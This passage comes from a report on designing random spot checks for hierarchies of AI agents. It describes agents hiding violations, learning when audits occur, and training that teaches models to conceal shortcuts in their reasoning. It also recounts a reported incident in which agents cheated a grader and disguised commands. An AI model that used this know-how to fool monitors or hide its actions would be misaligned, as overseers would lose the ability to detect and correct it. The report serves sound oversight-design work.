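All of these measures depend on the checker being able to find the violation. The coordinator misses 40% of violations and the overseer's checker misses 20%, so only 8% get past both if their mistakes are independent. If the coordinator also misses everything that the overseer's checker misses, 20% get past both. The overseer's checker then catches only half of the violations that the coordinator missed, instead of 80%.

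Deterrence depends more on how often checkers catch each kind of violation than on their average detection rate. If neither checker ever notices a tampered grader, a worker can tamper with graders without being caught, however often it is audited. A worker built on the same model as its checkers might find that gap easily, because it may overlook or excuse the same things. METR had a similar concern about its Hugging Face investigation, where one of the models involved in the incident also did the analysis.

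Some companies already rely heavily on agents to check other agents. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, whose agents write, test and release code that no human reviews. People write the specifications and choose the test scenarios. If the coding and testing agents misread a specification in the same way, those scenarios are the team's main chance of catching the error.

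The overseer can measure how much two checkers' mistakes overlap. Suppose it seeds 200 faults in tasks that the coordinators check, and they miss about 80. Its own checker, which misses about 20% of faults overall, then needs to examine only those 80, for $800. If it misses about 16 of them, its mistakes are probably close to independent of the coordinators'. If it misses about 40, almost all the faults it misses are ones the coordinators also miss, and a different model or a different kind of check would help more than extra checks of the same kind.

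### Checkers that give way to pressure or explanation

A checker that notices a violation can still be talked out of reporting it. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested this with nine language models that worked for a human auditor at a fictional manufacturer. In each of six cases, management gave two reasons why an account was lower than expected but provided documents for only one, so the evidence supported a figure midway between management's and the audit team's. Once a model had reached that figure, the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague, or the client's finance chief told it, without new evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low.

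The results were mostly reassuring. When the client asked for a lower figure, which would have made its profits look better, the models agreed in only 2 of 371 trials. It backfired when the client hinted at a job for the human auditor. The models then referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the client added an irrelevant sentence instead.

Pressure from inside the firm worked better. When the partner wanted a lower figure, two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, complied in 38 of 38 and 43 of 48 trials respectively. The six GPT-6 and Claude models almost never did, but they raised their estimates in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure, compared with 4% when nobody objected. In a hierarchy, the worker corresponds to the client and a senior coordinator to the partner, so an overseer should worry more about a senior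 coordinator that wants the job finished than about a worker that complains.

These six models also tended to give way on the same cases. They gave way in at most 5% of attempts on three of the cases and in 30% to 58% on the other three. Each model attempted each case only eight times, so at least three of the six must have given way on the case with the highest rate. This is slight evidence that different models can share a weakness.

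Wang used mild pressure and gave the models no argument. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which the audited agent could explain itself. The experiment used 150 borderline cases, such as whether to approve a model that performed badly for one group of customers. The auditor gave a first verdict, and in most versions the agent then replied. In 12% of cases, the auditor objected at first but approved the decision after the reply, although the agent had supplied no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent reduced this to 4%.

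When the agent couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. With so small a sample, the true rate could still be about 12% by the rule of three, which weakens the comparison. The changed verdicts are still worrying, because many real reviews let the agent respond. Strange Loop Canon suggests that an auditor withdraw an objection only if the agent supplies evidence that answers it, or if the auditor states why the objection no longer matters.

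### Peer reports

Comparing agents' reports with one another could save the overseer some checks. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows how to reward honesty this way even when nobody knows the right answer. An agent's observations affect what it should expect other agents to report, so the designer can reward each agent for how well its report predicts the others'.

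Suppose two coordinators check the same task, each with a detection rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and 1% of tasks contain a violation. A coordinator should expect the other to report a violation about 15% of the time if it has found an apparent violation itself, and about 2% of the time if it has found nothing. If a coordinator hides what it found, the system scores it on the 2% forecast instead of the more accurate 15% forecast, so it receives a lower score on average.

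In theory, this can make agents follow any rule they are capable of following, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Agents with different information or aims must have different expectations about their peers, the designer must know those expectations, and rewards must have no upper limit. The last assumption matters a great deal in the example. Being honest after finding something earns only 0.035 more than staying silent, on a scale where a perfect forecast earns 1. The overseer would have to multiply the scores by more than 450 to outweigh the 16 that a coordinator and worker gain from silence, which training code that limits rewards to a fixed range would not allow.

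Coordinators could also score well by agreeing with each other without checking anything. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is only one equilibrium of such schemes, and that equilibria in which the reports contain no information can produce scores at least as high. In the example, two honest coordinators score about 0.95 per task, while two that approve everything unseen score almost 1, because each predicts the other's approval almost perfectly. Coordinators with the same blind spot also score well, because they agree even when both miss a violation.

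*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) finds that peer scores can discourage large lies but don't remove the incentive to distort a report very slightly when agents report on a continuous scale. A coordinator might therefore report a serious fault but slightly understate how serious it is.

Some evidence suggests that the idea can work in training. Bergemann and colleagues describe an experiment by Qiu and others in which peer scores helped recover most of the accuracy that a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive. For an overseer, though, the safest use of peer reports is to choose which tasks to check. The overseer can directly check tasks on which two coordinators disagree, but it still needs seeded faults and random direct checks for those on which they agree.

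### Choosing the checkers and limiting contact

The checker for the overseer's direct checks should come from a different model family than the coordinators and workers, if a suitable one exists. In the training experiment described earlier, a second grader built on a different model helped identify answers that had fooled the first. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so the $800 overlap test with seeded faults is still worth running. The test should also include a message from a senior agent asking for approval, since Wang found that even models from the same company can respond differently to such pressure.

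Limiting contact between the checker and the worker protects the checker from bargaining and persuasion. The checker needs the task, the original output and independent logs, but it doesn't need to know which agent did the work or exchange messages with it. Workers sometimes have a good answer to an objection, so the software could let them submit new evidence once, after the checker has recorded its first verdict. The overseer can then count how often verdicts change and examine a few of those cases itself.

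How much power a coordinator should have over its workers depends on which of them the overseer trusts less. Bergemann and colleagues compare a monitor that can only approve or reject a stronger agent's work with one that can also restrict its actions or set its rewards. More power helps when the stronger agent is likely to have the wrong aims. It does harm when the monitor's aims are further from the right ones, because the monitor steers the agent toward its own aims. An overseer that doubts its coordinators could let them reject work but keep control of the workers' rewards.

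The coordinator should have no part in direct checks. The overseer's software should choose the tasks, work from the workers' original output and send the results straight to the overseer. A coordinator that learned in advance which tasks the software had chosen could report those honestly and hide violations in the rest.

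## Keeping the draw unpredictable

An overseer should announce the audit rate, because it deters a worker only if the worker knows it. But no agent should know the draw, which decides whether a particular task is checked, until the work is finished and can't be changed. The Gujarat trial handled its back-checks this way.

If the workers in the example knew which 100 tasks the software had picked, they could take shortcuts on the other 900. The overseer would then lose $180,000 a day without any check finding a problem.

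Ordinary scheduling can cause much of this damage even if nobody reveals a secret. A good test of any plan is whether a complete list of past checks would help someone predict the next one. The list wouldn't help if each task had an independent 10% chance of being checked.

### How routine makes checks predictable

Fixed intervals are the most obviously predictable schedule. If the software checks every tenth task, a worker that has just been checked can predict that its next nine tasks won't be.

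A quota of one random check per worker per day treats workers equally, uses exactly 100 checks, and gives each task a 10% chance of a check when the day begins, but it lets workers predict when they won't be checked. Once a worker has had its check, it faces no other until the next day. On average, that leaves 4.5 of its ten tasks unprotected, or 450 across the hierarchy. A rule against checking the same worker twice in a row causes the same problem. A minimum number of checks per worker is safe if the random draws continue after the worker has reached it.

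*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule would give AI developers time to prepare for outside evaluators, for example by curating documents. It points out that nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene all use unannounced inspections. But unannounced inspections are still easy to anticipate if they come about once a year. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found that for drug makers, mines and New York restaurants, the time since the last inspection is a good predictor of when the next one will come.

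The main evidence comes from American nursing homes, which inspectors must visit at least every 15 months. About 74% of inspections came 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one, and the chance of an inspection was close to zero for most of the first 35 weeks. Daily payroll records and patient assessments show that homes put less effort into care just after an inspection and more as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die when effort was low.

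Gandhi and colleagues then used a model of the homes' decisions to simulate other schedules. They estimate that the threat of inspection now saves 886 lives a year. With the same number of inspections, unpredictable timing would save 10% more lives, while fixed dates would save 12.9% fewer. Under unpredictable timing, the regulator would know slightly less about the homes' quality, because some inspections would come soon after the last one and others very late. The researchers measured the rise and fall in effort, but the 10% depends on their model.

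Effort in the nursing homes rose gradually with the risk of inspection, but behaviour in the example changes abruptly at the threshold, so predictable timing does more harm. Suppose half of the tasks had a 2% chance of a check and the other half had 18%, and the workers knew which tasks were in each half. The average chance would still be 10%, but the overseer would lose nearly $100,000 a day.

### Spending a fixed stock of checks

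Sometimes the number of checks is fixed, as it might be under an arms control treaty. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed how to spread a given number of inspections over a fixed span of time. The smallest case has two periods, one inspection, and an inspectee who wants to commit one violation. The inspectee gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. The inspectee can see whether the inspector came in the first period.

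Suppose the inspector comes in the first period with probability *p*. The inspectee can violate at once or wait:

violate at once: (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1 = 1 − 2*p*

wait: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

The inspectee gains by waiting only if the inspector uses the inspection in the first period. Otherwise the inspection is certain to come in the second, and the inspectee stays honest. When *p*, the probability of inspecting in the first period, is 1/3, the inspectee expects to gain 1/3 whether it cheats in the first period or waits. An inspector who tossed a fair coin would do worse, because the inspectee would wait and expect to gain 1/2. So the inspector should save the inspection for the second period with probability 2/3.

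Von Stengel extends this to *n* periods, *m* inspections and any number of violations. If a caught violation costs the inspectee *b* times what a successful one gains, the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

where

*s*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n*, 0) × *b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1) × *b*^(*m* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)

and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. In Dresher's case *b* is 1, so *s*(1, 0) is 1, *s*(2, 1) is 3, and *p* is 1/3 again. The inspector recalculates *p* each period from the periods and inspections that are left. The answer doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans or has already got away with, so an inspector can use it without knowing what earlier inspections missed. The model does assume that an inspection always finds a violation in progress and that the game ends when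 it does.

If being caught carries no extra penalty, *b* is 0 and the formula reduces to *m*/*n*, which makes every possible set of inspection periods equally likely. With a penalty, the inspector should save inspections for later periods. An inspection deters violations in every period until the inspector uses it, and if the penalty is heavy, even a small risk of an early inspection is enough to deter them. When there is only one inspection, the last period should be 1 + *b* times as likely to get it as any other.

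Suppose a worker has ten tasks and one check a day. A violation gains it 1 and the penalty if caught is 20, so its net loss when caught, *b*, is 19. The formula gives each of the first nine tasks a 3.4% chance of being checked and the last task a 69% chance. If checks are perfect and the overseer stops a caught worker for the day, the worker stays honest until its check. On average, it then has about 1.6 tasks left that it knows won't be checked, instead of the 4.5 it would have if every task were equally likely to be checked.

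The table compares ways to make about 100 checks a day. It shows the worst case, in which workers know the plan, see every check as it happens, and take a shortcut on every task that can no longer be checked.

| Plan | Tasks a day that are certain to go unchecked | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth task | 900 | $180,000 |
| One check per worker, all tasks equally likely | 450 | $90,000 |
| One check per worker, with von Stengel's odds | 155 | $31,000 |
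| 100 checks drawn from all 1,000 tasks as the day goes on | 9 | $1,800 |
| A separate 10% draw for each task | 0 | $0 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing each worker's separate stock of checks with one stock for the whole hierarchy. Only about nine tasks on average then come after the last check, though workers that could count every check might also take risks shortly before it. Von Stengel's odds are the best way to ration checks worker by worker, but they put most of the checks on the last task of the day, so the sample is awkward for estimating the violation rate. He suggests that a treaty could set an overall inspection frequency, with a public randomising device, instead of a fixed number of inspections.

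With a separate draw for each task, however, the number of checks varies. At a 10% rate, the software would select more than 100 tasks on almost half of all days. If it stopped at 100, tasks late in the day would be less likely to be checked, and the budget would become a fixed stock again. A monthly budget mostly solves this. With 3,000 checks for 30 days, the overseer could announce a rate of 9.6%, which is 50% above the threshold, and would run out of checks early in only about one month in 100.

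Limited staff can also make the timing of checks more regular. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a scheduling program for five inspectors who visit each site every five days on average. The program rejects a plan if the gaps between visits fail a statistical test for a *memoryless* process, in which the chance of a visit doesn't depend on past visits. Someone who can run the same program could still predict a plan that passes this test, so the program would also need a secret random input.

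### When a schedule works better

Random timing isn't always best. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm whose effort gradually improves the quality of its product. An inspection reveals the current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is good.

Under a fixed schedule, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. Inspections must be frequent enough to motivate it even then, which is more often than the rest of the cycle requires. Random inspections with a constant chance of occurring avoid this waste because the incentive is the same at every moment. If effort costs the firm half of what it would earn under continuous inspection, the paper's formulas imply that a fixed schedule needs 44% more inspections than random timing. If effort costs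 a tenth of those earnings, it needs nearly four times as many.

A fixed schedule works better than random inspection when the inspector mainly wants information and the firm needs little encouragement. Inspecting again right after the last inspection would reveal almost nothing, so it makes sense to wait until the firm's quality has become uncertain again. When incentives and information both matter, the best plan starts with a quiet period after each inspection. When that period ends, the inspector checks some of the firms, and the rest then face a constant chance of being inspected.

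The quiet period is safe in this model because quality lasts. A firm that neglects its product during the quiet period may still have a bad product at the next inspection. Most tasks in the example don't carry over this way, since checking today's task can't reveal a test that the worker skipped yesterday. A quiet period would therefore let the worker skip tests without being caught. The overseer could still schedule reviews of things that accumulate, such as the overall condition of the shared code, and keep the checks on single tasks random.

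*Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Ball and Knoepfle in which the choice between scheduled and random inspections depends on whether effort mainly produces breakthroughs or prevents breakdowns. Scheduled inspections suit work aimed at a breakthrough, because an agent that shirks delays the breakthrough and will probably still be on the project when the inspection comes. Random inspections suit maintenance. Neglect may cause a breakdown that ends the project before a distant inspection, so the agent needs to face some chance of an early one. Running tests is closer to maintenance, while scheduled reviews may better suit an agent searching for a new algorithm.

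Cetemen and colleagues study a single review in the middle of a project, when the employer can pay only a limited amount. A very early review reveals too little, and a late one leaves little future work to offer as a reward. They find that a random date can ease this trade-off, which could matter for an overseer that plans only one full review of a coordinator during a long job.

### Where the random numbers should come from

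Language models are bad at choosing at random, which is a problem if a coordinator is told to "check a random 10% of tasks" and picks the tasks itself. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers and to give each server an equal chance. With truly equal chances, an attacker who picks one server succeeds 75% of the time. The models inspected some servers so rarely that an attacker who had learned the pattern would succeed in 96.6% to 99.9% of attempts. Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words didn't fix the problem in the researchers' other tests.

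Models also avoid repeating themselves. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), when someone asks a chat model for a random sequence, the most common result contains no repetitions. Gu and colleagues found that a model that could see all its earlier choices spread them more evenly, but tended to move away from the last one. A coordinator with this habit would rarely check the same worker twice in a row, even without a rule against it.

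In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested auditing directly by asking four models to send a random 1% of customer requests to a human reviewer. Each model saw one request at a time. Out of 1,008 ordinary requests, Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none, Claude Sonnet 5 selected two, GPT-6 Luna selected four, and GPT-6 Sol selected nine, which is close to the 1% target.

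But GPT-6 Sol's choices were not random. In a second batch of 1,008 requests, it selected 17 of the 18 whose identifiers fitted a simple numerical pattern and none of the other 990. An overseer who looked only at the selection rate would have noticed nothing wrong. Telling the models not to use the identifier or any other part of the request didn't help, because they then selected nothing.

The study also found that agents with the same information tend to make the same "random" choice. In one task, four agents each had to decide separately whether to take part, and ideally a third of them would. When all four saw the same identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% expected from independent choices. When the agents were explicitly told to choose randomly and independently, 61% of groups were still unanimous. This is a problem for an overseer who relies on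 two coordinators to sample the same pool of work independently. If each reviews an independent 40% of tasks, 64% of tasks get at least one review, but only 40% do if both coordinators always pick the same tasks.

The models did much better when the researchers supplied a random number with each request. Each of the four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of those cases should have led to a review, so the tests give little evidence of how reliably the models handle rare selections. The requests were synthetic and the models had no tools, whereas many working agents could run a random number program. But the overseer would then have to trust the agent to run it only once and accept the result.

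The overseer's software can make the selection itself, so that no model has any part in the draw. Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating random numbers in trusted code, with a new draw for each decision. The software should use the operating system's secure random generator, never a number based on the date or the task's identifier, and should run where the agents can't read or change it. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) argues that further training can make models better at random sampling, but an overseer doesn't need this because ordinary software already produces good random numbers.

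### What a predictable draw does to the estimate

A predictable draw also gives the overseer a false picture of how common violations are. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, work out the size of the error. Let *v*₁ be the violation rate in checked work and *v*₀ the rate in unchecked work. The checks can only measure *v*₁, while the true rate is

*p* × *v*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *v*₀

The estimate is therefore too low by (1 − *p*) × (*v*₀ − *v*₁). When the draw is unpredictable, *v*₀ and *v*₁ are equal on average, so the average error is zero.

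Suppose an overseer audits 10% of 1,000 daily tasks, and violations occur in 1% of checked tasks and 5% of unchecked ones. The overseer estimates a violation rate of 1%, or 10 a day, but the true rate is 4.6%, or 46 a day. Correcting for missed violations and false alarms doesn't fix this estimate, because that correction accounts only for the checker's mistakes, not for the difference between checked and unchecked tasks. Collecting more data at the same audit rate only makes the overseer more confident in the wrong number.

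The overseer can look for this error by drawing a second random sample from finished tasks that nobody checked at the time. If the violation rate is clearly higher in that sample, something about the original checks was predictable. With the example's checker, each sample would need about 665 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 1% and 5%. The two samples together would use the whole budget for about 13 days, so it makes sense to build them up slowly from ordinary checks.

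### Checking after the work is done

The best protection is to make the draw only after the worker has handed in the task. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a check begins after an action is final, it can't reveal the draw beforehand. The worker's behaviour then can't depend on whether that task gets a check, so the estimate is free of this bias.

Waiting also solves the problem of a fixed stock of checks. The software can let 100 tasks finish, choose ten of them at random to check, and repeat this with the next 100. Every task has exactly a 10% chance of being checked, the checks never run out early, and no worker can count on going unchecked after a check, because the next batch has its own ten.

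A late check can deter as well as an early one if the penalty reaches something that outlasts the worker, because the threshold doesn't depend on when the damage happens. But late checks save less through catches. If half of the $200 loss has already happened by the time of the check, checking a task that contains a violation saves $80 on average instead of $160. Checks then pay for themselves through catches alone only if more than one task in eight contains a violation.

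Some harms are complete as soon as the agent acts. A later check can't recall an email that contained confidential data, and it may not recover a payment or a file that had no backup. Other workers may have built on a faulty result before the check.

If only a few tasks carry such risks, the overseer can check all of them before they take effect, so there is no draw to keep secret. In the example, checking 20 such tasks a day would cost $200. The remaining 80 checks would cover 8.2% of the other 980 tasks, above the 6.4% threshold. If there are too many to check them all, the software can hold every irreversible action for a fixed time, whether or not it has selected the task, while the checker examines a random sample. This delays honest work, and since the checker misses 20% of violations, some harmful actions will get through even when it examines every one.

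## When agents can hide what they did

Even an unpredictable check is useless if the worker has already removed the evidence. This report has so far treated the detection rate as depending only on the checker and the kind of violation, but a worker that can alter its records or make a shortcut look legitimate partly controls that rate.

### How hiding changes the threshold

Suppose a worker in the example can hide a violation at a cost of 0.2, in units of the task reward, and that this cuts the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.1. The threshold formula then becomes

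*p\** = (*g* − cost of hiding) / ((detection rate after hiding − *f*) × *S*)

At a penalty of 20, this is 0.8 / (0.08 × 20), or 50%, instead of 6.4%. The overseer would need 500 checks a day, five times the budget.

| Can the worker hide a violation? | Rate needed at *S* = 10 | At *S* = 20 | At *S* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 12.8% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Yes, at a cost of 0.2, and checks find 10% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
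| Yes, at no cost, and checks find 10% | impossible | 62.5% | 25% |
| Yes, at a cost of 0.2, and nothing survives | impossible | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, a check can't tell a hidden violation from honest work. It flags both at the false-alarm rate of 2%, so no audit rate or penalty makes honesty the better choice.

If the overseer makes the usual 100 checks and the penalty is 20, a worker gets 0.6 on average from a hidden violation and −0.04 from honest work. Workers that can hide violations will therefore commit one in every task, which will cost the overseer about $199,000 a day. The checks will catch only about ten of the 1,000 violations. If the overseer corrects that figure using a detection rate of 0.8, it will conclude that about 10% of tasks contain a violation.

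### What Gans and Holden prove

In 1990 the economist Arun Malik found that the highest possible fine may not be best when offenders can work to avoid detection, because a higher fine leads them to work harder at it. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, apply this approach to AI agents. In their model, an agent chooses whether to take an authorised or an unauthorised action, and how thoroughly to hide the unauthorised one.

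AI agents differ from Malik's setting in two ways. The developer sets the size of the penalty, so the agent's wealth doesn't limit it. But an agent may hide its actions with the developer's computing resources, which can cost the agent nothing. When hiding does have a cost, teams can share it. If one worker spends 20 on finding a way to hide violations and 100 workers use it on all 1,000 of the day's tasks, the cost is 0.02 per task, and the threshold rises from 50% to 61%.

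#### Stronger checks and better hiding

According to the first two propositions, when the overseer checks more often, some agents stop violating, and those that continue hide their violations more thoroughly. The chance of catching an agent that still violates can therefore fall as the audit rate rises.

In the example, hiding a violation lowers a worker's payoff by 0.2, so it is worthwhile only when the audit rate is above 1.4%. If gains from violations vary evenly between 0 and 2, doubling the audit rate from 1% to 2% reduces violations from about 922 a day to 884, but workers now hide the ones they still commit. The checks therefore catch about two violations a day instead of seven.

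Agents that keep breaking rules can also do more harm to third parties, because hiding a violation may cause further damage. For example, breaking into another system to alter a record is worse than the shortcut the agent wanted to hide.

#### When rare checks are enough

The next two propositions give the conditions under which the overseer can deter every type of agent, including those with the most to gain and those best at hiding. For each way of breaking the rules, Gans and Holden divide the agent's net gain by the detection probability that remains after concealment, take the largest result, and divide it by the penalty. Without false alarms, the formula above does the same. If the result is finite for every way of breaking the rules, a large enough penalty can make the required audit rate as low as the overseer likes. If it is infinite for even one, neither more checks nor a larger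 penalty can deter every type.

Rare random checks can therefore deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- Evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't learn the draw before it acts.
- The penalty can be larger than the reward for the task.

The first condition is easy to misjudge, because a heavier penalty also makes more thorough hiding worthwhile. In the example, a penalty of 100 would lower the threshold for partly hidden violations to 10%, which the budget just covers. But suppose workers can also remove the evidence completely, which lowers their payoff by 0.5. At a penalty of 20 and a 10% audit rate, they prefer partial hiding. At a penalty of 100, they switch to complete removal, and the overseer catches violations only by accident. Violating the rules then still yields 0.3 on average, while honest work yields −0.2.

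#### When the agent can learn the draw

The fifth proposition covers agents that can find out whether a check is coming by giving up some payoff. Such an agent can work honestly when it learns of a check and violate when it learns there is none. In the example, it gains 1 by violating on each unchecked task, so finding out is worth 1 − *p* on average, where *p* is the probability of a check. If finding out lowers its payoff by 0.3, the overseer has to check at least 70% of tasks to remove the incentive to find out.

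The penalty doesn't appear in this calculation because an agent that knows the draw always avoids it. Raising the penalty therefore can't reduce the required rate below this floor. Plans that combine rare checks with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to agents that know the draw, because such an agent can get nearly the whole gain when almost every task is unchecked. Zhu and colleagues found that agents could learn the draw with no effort on the software they measured. The floor for that software is 100%, unless the overseer makes the draw after the work is finished.

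#### Making the agent cautious

Gans and Holden also consider a developer that picks a grader at random and can choose how risk-averse the agent is about its score. Suppose the developer is equally likely to pick a lenient or a strict grader. A trick earns 2 from the lenient grader and −1 from the strict one, while honest work earns 0 from both. An agent that maximizes its average score uses the trick, but a sufficiently risk-averse one doesn't. Greater risk aversion lowers the value of the trick but can also make the agent hide it better. No amount of risk aversion helps if the trick, after subtracting the effort of hiding it, scores at least as well as honest work even with the grader most likely to expose it.

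This would require deliberately changing the training objective, since ordinary training gives an agent little reason to avoid risk. Under random grading, an agent can also learn to score equally well with every grader while the real quality of its work remains uneven.

These results assume an agent that understands the checks and responds to them correctly. Gans and Holden note that a stated penalty might not change an AI agent's behaviour, so the conditions show what an overseer has to protect but not whether a particular model will respond.

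### Penalties that train agents to hide

Training can make a model hide its cheating even if the model never reasons about checks. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) treats a penalty as a form of natural selection, like a pesticide that leaves resistant insects alive. A model tries many behaviours during training. If a monitor finds open cheating more often than hidden cheating, hidden cheating keeps more of its reward and becomes more common.

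In the basic model, the monitor examines every task and a detected cheat loses only its reward. Hidden cheating then pays better than open cheating when

detection rate for open cheating − detection rate for hidden cheating > cost of hiding

In the example, the difference of 0.7 exceeds the cost of 0.2, so training favours hiding. When a task can't be done honestly, hidden cheating is worse than giving up only if the monitor catches more than 80% of it. The example's checker catches 80% when nobody hides anything. A fine on top of the lost reward helps only if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than honest work. In Hochberg's own example, the fine would have to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

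A penalty can still restore honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can do. On other tasks, the agent cheats and hides it. In Hochberg's example, it does this whenever it thinks there is more than an 8% chance that the task is impossible. Concealment is therefore likely to appear first on difficult or badly specified tasks.

The penalty may also seem to work for a while. The time until hidden cheating overtakes open cheating depends on the logarithm of how rare hidden cheating was at the start. Starting with one hidden cheat per million open ones, instead of one per thousand, would only double that time.

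The model's payoffs are invented, and Hochberg says its application to language models is untested, but earlier experiments fit the general pattern. In one that Hochberg describes, researchers penalised language models for answers that a lie detector flagged. Models trained against a less accurate detector deceived in more than 85% of their responses. Models trained with a more accurate detector, or with tighter limits on how far training could change them, gave honest answers.

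#### A penalty on written reasoning

A training mistake at Google shows the same problem in a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The run wasn't part of any released model, including Gemini 4 Argon.

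During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor searching the reasoning for such words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably become more common.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, though two small runs are too little evidence to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere. The safest rule for an overseer is to read the reasoning during checks but never to reward or penalise what it contains. Even then, the overseer should rely mainly on the finished work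 and the log of actions.

OpenAI goes further and, according to Hochberg, leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, to avoid teaching models to evade the monitors. This keeps the monitors useful for measurement but gives up their deterrent effect in training. An overseer can instead use some checks for penalties and keep others out of training.

### What a falling catch rate can mean

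A drop in confirmed catches doesn't by itself show that spot checks are deterring violations. If catches fall from eight per 100 checks to one, violations may have fallen from 10% of tasks to about 1%, or they may still be at 10%, with agents trying to hide every one.

The same is true of crime statistics. Gans and Holden cite a 2008 model by Langlais in which harsher policies can reduce arrests while crime rises. Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, finds a similar effect for *honeytokens*, fake passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder uses them. When intruders can easily test whether a password is real, they may trigger fewer alarms without attacking fewer real systems. An overseer that plants opportunities to cheat has the same problem if agents learn to recognise them.

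Hochberg proposes a *divergence test*, which compares the checker used in training with an independent one that is better at finding hidden violations. If the two have the same false-alarm rate and are equally good at finding open violations, then

difference in flagged share = (independent detection rate − ordinary detection rate) × share of tasks with hidden violations

where both detection rates are for hidden violations. Suppose the ordinary checker finds 10% of them and the independent one finds 60%. If the independent checker flags 4.9% of tasks and the ordinary one 2.4%, then 5% of tasks contain a hidden violation.

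An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 880 tasks per checker. The overseer could set aside 20 of its 100 daily checks for the independent checker and never use the results in training. At that rate, it would collect the sample in about six weeks, and the other 80 checks would still cover 8% of tasks, enough to deter open violations at a penalty of 20.

Agreement between the checkers proves much less than disagreement, because a worker may have found a way to hide from both. The checkers should therefore examine different evidence. For example, one could examine the action log and the other the results of tests the worker hasn't seen. The overseer also has to measure each checker's detection rate on seeded faults that someone has tried to hide.

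Hochberg's analysis of 266 published training runs shows that a low deception score can be misleading. The runs trained coding models to pass a visible test and penalized them using a *probe*, a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In 119 runs, the final model had a low deception score, but in 75 of those, its pass rate was more than ten percentage points lower when extra, unseen tests were included. A second check, which applied the same probe to an unchanged copy of the original model, rejected 52 of the 119. Of the 67 that passed both checks, 33 still had a gap of more than ten points.

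In these runs, behaviour was better overall when penalties were stronger. Very large gaps, of more than 30 points, appeared in 72% of runs without a penalty and in 53%, 34% and 14% of runs as the penalty rose. But a low score was poor evidence that any particular model had improved, so an overseer should judge a penalty by testing the work itself.

### The incentives behind the Hugging Face incident

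The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 expected a check that didn't exist. OpenAI had asked them to exploit particular software flaws and submit the secret answers this would reveal. According to METR, within four hours they developed a cheat that worked on any task, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. The published description of the test had led them to expect a check of how they got the answers, but Gans and Holden point out that the grader checked only whether the answers were correct.

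Many of the tasks also seemed impossible. Hochberg reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their shared message board. Stopping earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would lose them at most the credit for the task. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse than stopping, and it was better whenever it had some chance of success. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had no credit left to lose.

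With so small a penalty, the overseer in the running example couldn't deter violations even by checking every task.

Gans and Holden conclude that two of their three conditions failed. The penalty was too small, and the grader was fixed in advance, which gave agents a reason to learn about it. The evidence largely survived. Agents disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, but OpenAI saw no attempt that changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

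*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) emphasizes the records more. In its model, the attack occurred only when agents expected an audit, could reach the records, and all of this happened without any actual detection. If agents expect an audit but can't reach the records, they have no reason to attack. The two accounts are compatible, because agents act on what they believe about a record. A secure log doesn't prevent an attack by agents that think they can change it, so the overseer should tell them they can't. The model's agents don't learn from experience, but the paper warns that real ones would stop fearing an audit if they watched others break the rules for days without consequences.

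### Keeping the evidence out of reach

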